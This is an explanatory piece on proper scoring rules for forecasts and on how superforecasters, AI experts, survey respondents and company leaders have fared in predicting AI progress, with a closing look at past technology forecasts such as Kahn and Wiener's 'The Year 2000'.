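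A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score is proper because it squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Mona thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she reports 100%, it worsens to 0.30. If the rule used the gap without squaring it, her expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better by claiming to be certain.

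The logarithmic score is also proper. It depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the outcome)

The logarithmic score penalizes confident misses much more heavily than the Brier score does. Its penalty is 0.69 if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 50%, 4.6 for 1% and infinite for 0%, whereas the Brier penalty for a single forecast can never exceed 1. Suppose Pavel forecasts the same ten events and says 99% and 1% where Mona said 80% and 20%. His Brier score is 0.196, better than Olga's 0.25, but his average logarithmic penalty is 0.93, worse than Olga's 0.69. Pavel knows more than Olga about which events will happen, but two of his near-certain forecasts were wrong, and a person who staked almost everything on them would have lost heavily both times.

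*Automated Oracle* points out that one mistake made with 99% confidence can dominate a forecaster's whole logarithmic score, so a cautious person with few questions to answer may move every forecast towards 50%. The Brier score, by contrast, gives little credit for judging small risks well. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, while their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. The choice of score could therefore decide who looks better on questions about AI catastrophe, where the disagreement is largely about how small the probability is.

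Even a proper scoring rule can fail to encourage honest forecasts if a tournament organiser pays only the winner. Forecasters then have a reason to exaggerate, because exaggerated forecasts score worse on average but have a better chance of finishing first.

### Scoring dates and quantities

A forecaster can express an AI timeline as a 90% interval, a range of dates that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the right answer. If only 60% of someone's 90% intervals contain it, the intervals are too narrow.

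In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers to forecast the answers to 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of the leading AI companies. When he analysed their 90% intervals a few months later (Carlini, 2025), it was too early to know the answers, but already clear that many readers had been overconfident.

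For example, suppose five people are 90% sure that a number lies between 10 and 20, and five others are 90% sure that it lies between 30 and 40. Whatever the number is, at least five of the ten will be wrong. Carlini found this pattern in readers' answers to a question about how the best AI system would rank in a well-known programming contest. No possible answer lay within more than half of their intervals, although anyone who was unsure could have given a range from 0% to 100%. Some readers were confident that AI would still rank in the bottom half of contestants, though the best model at the time could probably already do better.

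Carlini saw similar overconfidence across the other questions. Some readers gave a 90% interval of only $300 billion to $500 billion for the value of the most valuable AI laboratories, while one gave $2 billion to $20 trillion. Both readers who expected AI to transform everything and readers who expected little from it gave narrow intervals. The readers were volunteers, many of whom had probably never practised giving intervals, so professional forecasters may do better. The result is still relevant to AI timelines, because narrow distributions centred on different dates cannot all be right.

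Coverage has the same weakness as calibration, because a forecaster could achieve 90% coverage without knowing anything by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one. The interval score avoids this by penalising width as well as misses. For a 90% interval, the penalty is the width plus, if the answer falls outside the interval, 20 times its distance from the nearest end. Suppose one person gives 2028 to 2040 for a milestone and another gives 2026 to 2050. If the milestone arrives in 2030, their penalties are 12 and 24, so the narrower interval scores better. If it arrives in 2027, the first person's penalty is 12 + 20 × 1 = 32 and the second's is still 24, so the wider interval scores better.

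The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution instead of two endpoints. It treats a forecast of a date as a long series of yes-or-no questions about whether the event will have happened by each point in time, and adds up the squared gaps:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by time x, and y is the time it happened. The expression 1(y ≤ x) equals 0 before the event happens and 1 from then on.

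A version with whole years is easy to work out by hand. For example, Quinn thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2028, 2029 or 2030, and it arrives in 2029.

| By the end of | Quinn's probability | Had it happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 2028 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| 2029 | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |
| 2030 | 100% | Yes | 0 |

The total is 0.375 years. Someone who was certain of 2027 would score 2, and someone who was certain of 2028 would score 1, because that is how many years each was off. Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS rewards being close. It also rewards Quinn for admitting uncertainty.

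### Are crowds well calibrated?

In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a test of calibration in *PNAS* (an earlier version is titled *The knowability of the future*). They collected about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays a dollar and costs 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Metaculus collects forecasts without trading. The questions covered twelve subjects, and the forecasts were made hours to years ahead.

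Overall, the crowds were very well calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос: можно ли предсказать будущее?* (2026), the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when much of the relevant information did not exist yet. Accuracy improved as the event approached, mainly because participants became better at telling which events would happen. The Brier score measures calibration as reliability and this improvement as resolution.

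The crowds gave too high a probability to events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low a probability to events connected with elections. Good overall calibration can hide such errors because they may cancel out. If technology events given 60% happen 50% of the time, and an equal number of election events given 60% happen 70% of the time, the combined forecasts will look perfectly calibrated.

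The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote "Can't beat that" about the match between forecasts and frequencies (Tabarrok, 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*). Decker disagrees, because Olga's forecasts would pass the same test. Decker therefore compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently did better, except against sports betting, which is itself a market. On geopolitics, they also beat Uppsala University's system for predicting combat deaths. The markets' forecasts were therefore informative as well as calibrated.

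The bias on technology doesn't show that forecasts of AGI are too early, because it is an average over many kinds of technology question. A crowd could easily be too hopeful about whether a product will launch by June and too cautious about what it will be able to do. A sample of resolved questions also contains few long-range ones. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 will normally have resolved by 2026 only if the event has already happened, so the questions still open could have quite different results.

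### Why AI timelines are hard to score

Testing forecasts of rare events takes a very large number of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a set of unrelated events, and a critic thinks the true chance is far lower. Even if the forecaster is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 events will happen. The critic could reject the 1% figure at the usual 5% significance level only after about 300 events had all failed to happen. For a probability of 0.12%, the sceptics' final median for an AI catastrophe in the 2023 debate, the number is about 2,500, but that forecast can be tested only once.

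Questions about AI also tend to succeed or fail together. A better training method can raise scores on mathematics, programming and science tests in the same year, so a forecaster who underestimates one will probably underestimate the others. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with each other, they carry about as much information as this number of independent questions:

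n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Twenty benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.3 between them provide about as much information as three independent questions, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) is about 3. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as two.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 2.3%, 7.2%, 9.3% and 20.1% to the levels of progress that AI went on to reach on four benchmarks. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of these probabilities, about 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence against the forecasts. If the results depended entirely on the same underlying progress, the chance could be as high as the smallest probability, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That would still be a bad result, but much closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

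The most important questions can't be scored yet. Each year without AGI is evidence against the forecasters who expected it soonest, but only weak evidence unless they were confident it would arrive that year. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years if it hasn't already arrived, another gives it 1%, and an observer trusts them equally. After one year without AGI, the observer should trust the second forecaster only slightly more, by 50.8% to 49.2%. After ten years without it, the split would be about 58% to 42%.

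Researchers can score short-range questions in the meantime, but people who disagree about timelines may get similar scores. The two sides in the 2023 debate differed mainly about later decades, so their scores could be almost identical until 2030.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock suggested a way to reward effort on questions that won't resolve for decades. An organiser recruits two groups of skilled forecasters and keeps them apart. Each person's score depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median, so the organiser can pay them immediately instead of waiting until 2100. Because the groups can't coordinate, the natural way to predict the other group's median is to study the question carefully. In an experiment with questions that could be resolved, people scored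 this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute used the method for long-range questions in its 2022 tournament.

The main objection is that reciprocal scoring rewards consensus. Suppose someone has good reasons to give AGI by 2040 a 60% chance but expects the other group's median to be 20%. If that expectation is right, a squared penalty would be 0.4², or 0.16, for the honest answer and zero for an answer of 20%. The method rewards honest predictions of what the other group will say, which match honest forecasts about AI only if the other group is likely to find the same evidence equally convincing. If both groups share a mistaken assumption, such as that the world always changes slowly, their members can all score very well and still be wrong about AI.

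This is a serious problem for AI timelines, where the people with unusual views may be the ones with unusual knowledge. The experiment can't rule it out, because ordinary questions with known answers may not divide people the way AI timelines do. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of the other group's. But the rewards would then apply only to the predictions, so people would again have no incentive to be accurate in their own forecasts, which are the ones readers care about.

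### Does a single probability hide ignorance?

All of these scores assume that a probability is the right thing to ask for. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that a probability does not separate randomness from ignorance. If someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star seems to be 1/3, judging by those faces. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, and as many as four could have one.

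Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief" and the 4/6 "Plausibility". Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it from 1. The gap between them is ignorance. When nothing is unknown, both equal the probability. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, so a single figure leaves out most of what a policymaker needs to know.

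Lohn shows that, in these terms, the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 debate might have had the same Belief in catastrophe, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250.

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

The probability here is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, for and against. Lohn invented these figures to show that the groups could disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. But the groups' stated reasons suggest that they also differed over the evidence for catastrophe.

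A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them in light of evidence, can reply that these probabilities already account for ignorance. If each hidden face on Lohn's die has a 1/3 chance of being a star, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, the same as for a die with six visible faces, two of them stars. A bet on the next roll is worth the same on either die. But uncovering one more face of Lohn's die would raise the chance of a star to 44% or lower it to 28%, while the chance for the other die would stay at 33%. Forecasters can therefore convey their ignorance by also reporting how far their forecasts would move in response to new evidence. The Bayesian also has to state what they assume about the hidden faces. Lohn's formula effectively assumes a starting probability of 50%, which many people would find strange for human extinction.

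Belief and Plausibility also have problems, especially when an analyst combines several experts' judgments. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on whether the rest of their confidence represents ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe, and on how the analyst handles conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule spreads the conflict over the other categories, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

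| What the remaining 85% and 80% represent | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming. Forecasts given as a Belief and a Plausibility are also hard to score. An expert's Belief of 0.1% and Plausibility of 99.7% are consistent with almost any outcome, whereas a probability of 25% gets a definite score once the answer is known.

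The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. A Bayesian could welcome both questions, since the answers would help show whether a forecast of 20% rests on years of study or is little more than a guess. Lohn mainly wants to communicate risk better rather than measure it more accurately. Nobody can yet test which approach is more accurate for AI catastrophes, because that would require several catastrophes to check the forecasts against.

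## Who has been most accurate about AI so far?

Most people who forecast AI progress between 2021 and 2025 expected it to be slower than it was. Superforecasters usually missed by more than AI experts did. But no group has been right about everything, and some people who predicted test scores well were badly wrong about revenue.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest formal test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

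Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Everyone answered questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random set of 45 questions about nearer-term events.

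By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the level of progress AI actually reached.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
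| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they also thought each of the four outcomes less likely than not. If the outcomes count as independent evidence, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If all four came from the same surge in AI progress, the olympiad result alone gives a fairer comparison, and the odds are only about 4 to 1.

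Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Because the superforecasters overestimated change in this field, a general belief that the world changes slowly can't explain their errors on AI. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

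Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

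We can learn little about AI from the success of the no-change rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rule works well for those, but it would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

#### Why short-run accuracy didn't settle the long-run dispute

The tournament's organisers had hoped that the short-run results would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Participants who were more accurate about 2025 did not tend towards either view. When the institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their views on risk, the correlations were all close to zero.

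A good record on near-term questions doesn't prove that fears of AI are exaggerated, as a superforecaster might argue, or that AI is dangerous, as an expert who predicted the olympiad gold might argue. In disputes about dates, too, a forecaster's score on questions about 2025 may be a poor guide to how well they can judge 2050.

A person's score on a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill, which weakens any correlation with it. A study with 169 participants would also often miss a true correlation much below 0.2. Most of the questions were not about AI. Accuracy on AI questions alone might be more informative, but four heavily overlapping results are too few to tell.

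Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They think people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the outcome. If so, people are most careful when answering short-run questions, and their prior beliefs can influence their distant forecasts much more.

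### Eighteen months of faster progress

More recent forecasts also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of predictions, including some of his own, with events. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had done better, but company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

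Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. The table shows some of the forecasts he reviewed. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
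| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He did not expect scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030.

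Forecasts of the economy as a whole were much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. So a forecaster could greatly underestimate how fast AI would improve and still be about right on how much it would change ordinary life in the short run. Someone who predicted the benchmark scores but expected immediate mass unemployment would have made the opposite mistake.

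Todd's review is a useful but rough comparison. He did not calculate Brier scores for the groups, and the company leaders never answered the panel's questions. Their remarks in interviews and essays leave room for interpretation about what they were predicting and for when. Todd also favours early dates, though he is open about his own wrong predictions.

#### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, so its accuracy is easier to judge. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, an event the scenario placed a year after publication would happen 13 to 17 months after publication. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

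The average combines very different results. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, was surprisingly slow. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central version of the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

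The people grading these predictions also wrote them, though most of the underlying figures are public. The result also depends on how the grades are combined. In February 2026, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged by category and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. The group has also underestimated the speed of progress at least once. In August 2026, even under its most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues concluded three months later that this had probably happened.

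### A survey that got several benchmarks right

Not every group underestimated AI. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so two of the starting scores below have a second figure.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
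|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the reported result was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error.

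The FrontierMath forecast was also less impressive than it looks. The median among people who answered before o3 was around 30% below the final score, and the median among those who answered afterwards was around 10% above it. The overall figure was nearly perfect because the first group's low forecasts offset the second group's overreaction to the new model.

Respondents were mostly followers of the AI Digest on social media and readers of its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Of the 73% with some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years of it or less. The survey results don't support the idea that people with short timelines understand AI better. Respondents with timelines beyond 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark forecasts than those with earlier ones, but the difference was well within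 chance (p = 0.39).

The short horizon probably helped more, because small errors about the rate of progress compound. If an ability doubles every four months and a forecaster thinks it doubles every seven, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 14 after three. Participants in the 2022 tournament had to look about three years ahead for the olympiad result.

The same respondents were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks, even over one year. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the real one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed revenue would double or triple, when it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given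 only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, so their confidence there was reasonable, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

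### Mathematics

The largest known forecasting error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems.

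It took less than two years. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. He also reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

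Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann proof, so one could argue that it doesn't fully meet the researchers' milestone. That might change the exact date AI passed the test, but it wouldn't account for a gap of nearly three decades.

Many others shared the researchers' doubts. Todd gave the milestone a 7% chance by December 2027, even though he was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having an original idea, as had many people who knew the benchmarks well. The benchmarks could not test this assumption because every problem on them already had a solution. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

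### Why were so many forecasts too slow?

Todd attributes many of his errors to two mistakes. One was expecting progress to slow towards its earlier rate. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure that this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The LEAP panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon fit this explanation well. Starting from the record of 1.5 hours in April 2026, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was the median expert's forecast. The more recent doubling time of four months gives about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's six. The experts apparently expected the long-run trend to hold. That is a sensible assumption in general, because a short run of fast progress is often noise, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

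#### Reading percentages as distances

Todd's other mistake was to treat every percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the best score rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, leading many people to expect that real progress would take years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on it.

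Statisticians often handle this by working with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretch out the scale near 0% and 100%. This can make a large difference, as on FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that gain for another nine months gives 70% in percentage points, but 91% in log-odds, which is very close to the actual 94%.

However, this success depends on the starting point. From o3's score of 24% in December 2024, extrapolating in log-odds gives 55% for September 2026 and extrapolating in percentage points gives 53%, both far too low. A better scale would have helped people who started from 2%, but people who started from o3's score would also have needed to expect progress to speed up.

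#### Knowing too little about AI

Superforecasters might have done badly because few of them work on AI. Some evidence for this comes from forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, began in 2021. The professional forecasters he recruited through the company Hypermind predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%.

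According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Hypermind forecasters missed by the widest margin overall, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated the pace of progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* instead reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. Both sources agree that progress was faster than expected, so the forecasting contests are better evidence that the groups generally underestimated it than of which group was further off.

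AI's progress in forecasting is an interesting test for superforecasters because they know the field so well. Nate Silver said AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which introduced an update to ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasting. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster predicted that closing the last part of the gap would be "brutally hard" for AI.

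By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses old human forecasts and leaves out teamwork, which makes superforecasters more accurate. The objection is reasonable against the claim that AI has overtaken superforecasters at their best. It is a weaker defense of the forecast that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match them, since AI has come close within about one year.

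Expertise didn't prevent errors in mathematics either, since AI researchers made the 2054 forecast. Knowing the field may reduce error on familiar benchmarks but help little when AI does something new.

#### Luck in a fast period

Some forecasters may look accurate simply because they always expect rapid progress, and progress happened to be rapid. Benchmarks, revenue and mathematics all depend on the same models, so 18 months of results are closer to one observation than to dozens. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters' answers might have been the most accurate, even though everyone's skill would have been the same.

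In an earlier survey by Katja Grace, 352 AI researchers predicted in 2016 when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events after the release of ChatGPT and concluded that, overall, they had been "just right". Yet many AI researchers badly underestimated progress in the years that followed. Either the experts became worse at forecasting, which seems unlikely, or the pace of AI changed and most of them didn't foresee it.

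Luck can't fully explain who was most accurate, because even forecasters with the same general outlook made different forecasts. Todd and the median LEAP expert saw the same time horizons, and their forecasts differed by a factor of almost two. But one period of fast progress isn't enough to tell whether Todd has a better method or is only more optimistic by temperament.

### The record of company leaders

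This doubt applies most strongly to the heads of AI companies, who have predicted rapid progress for years. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's article from March 2025, compared trusting them about AI with trusting tobacco executives about the safety of tobacco, and thought no amount of intelligence or ability could outweigh such strong incentives. The last 18 months are evidence against dismissing these leaders entirely, but incentives may still affect their forecasts, because someone who says "soon" for commercial reasons will also be right whenever progress is fast.

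By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders.

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by late 2025.
- Elon Musk of xAI predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

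The site selects the loudest predictions, which are probably worse than average, and five cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Altman's prediction is also vague enough that people could dispute whether it came true, since programmers were already handing work to AI agents that year.

The accuracy of Amodei's prediction depends on whose code is counted and how strictly the deadline is applied. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Infobae, citing a company filing, reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. The prediction was wrong for the world's code as a whole when its deadline passed, but it came true for Anthropic's code within about 18 months, at the slow end of Todd's rule. Someone planning a year ahead would have done better to believe Amodei and allow for delay than to assume he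 was making it up, but a hiring manager who took the date literally would have made a serious mistake.

AI company leaders also have an advantage in short-term forecasting because they decide what their companies will build next. Their forecasts for the next six months partly describe work already under way. Forecasting AGI means allowing for discoveries nobody has made, and leaders may know little more about those than other experts do.

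The recent record settles little about their longer forecasts. If the events in those forecasts also take between one and three times as long as leaders say, Demis Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of AGI in two to three years would put it anywhere from late 2028 to late 2035. The factor may also be different for longer forecasts, since Todd calculated it from predictions about months rather than years.

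The most important predictions are still unresolved. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Missing that prediction would be a much more serious failure than being a year off on a product or coding milestone. If progress slows before spring 2030, leaders who notice early and move their dates back would show that they had been following the evidence. If they keep promising AGI in two or three years, their success so far would look like luck.

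## How accurate were forecasts of other technologies?

We can't tell from one period of fast AI progress whether people who readily expect new technology are good forecasters or just lucky. Forecasts of other technologies go back more than a century and include many inventions that never arrived. Researchers who check these forecasts usually find that fewer than half came true, and that those about computing did much better than most.

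It is harder to establish whether people generally expect too little or too much of technology. Most samples consist of predictions that something will happen, so they can include inventions that failed to arrive but leave out those that nobody predicted.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list with the help of eight experts. As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been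 thinking. About 45 of the hundred forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computing and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in other fields. They were right about business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap long-distance communication. Their worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggests that the computing and communication forecasts did better because the equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

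But forecasters could not have identified the successful fields in advance from visible trends alone. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay points out that materials, transport and medicines had also been improving quickly. He says that anyone who extended those trends from 1966, as the Hudson Institute did, would have expected far more progress than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

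Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been much too confident. They described a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the original hundred a probability above 83%. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions are usually right 70–80% of the time.

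### Did the predictions come true on time?

Albright's experts judged whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also tested whether events happened at about the predicted time, allowing an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. An event that someone in 1990 predicted for 2000 therefore had to happen between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of longer ones did.

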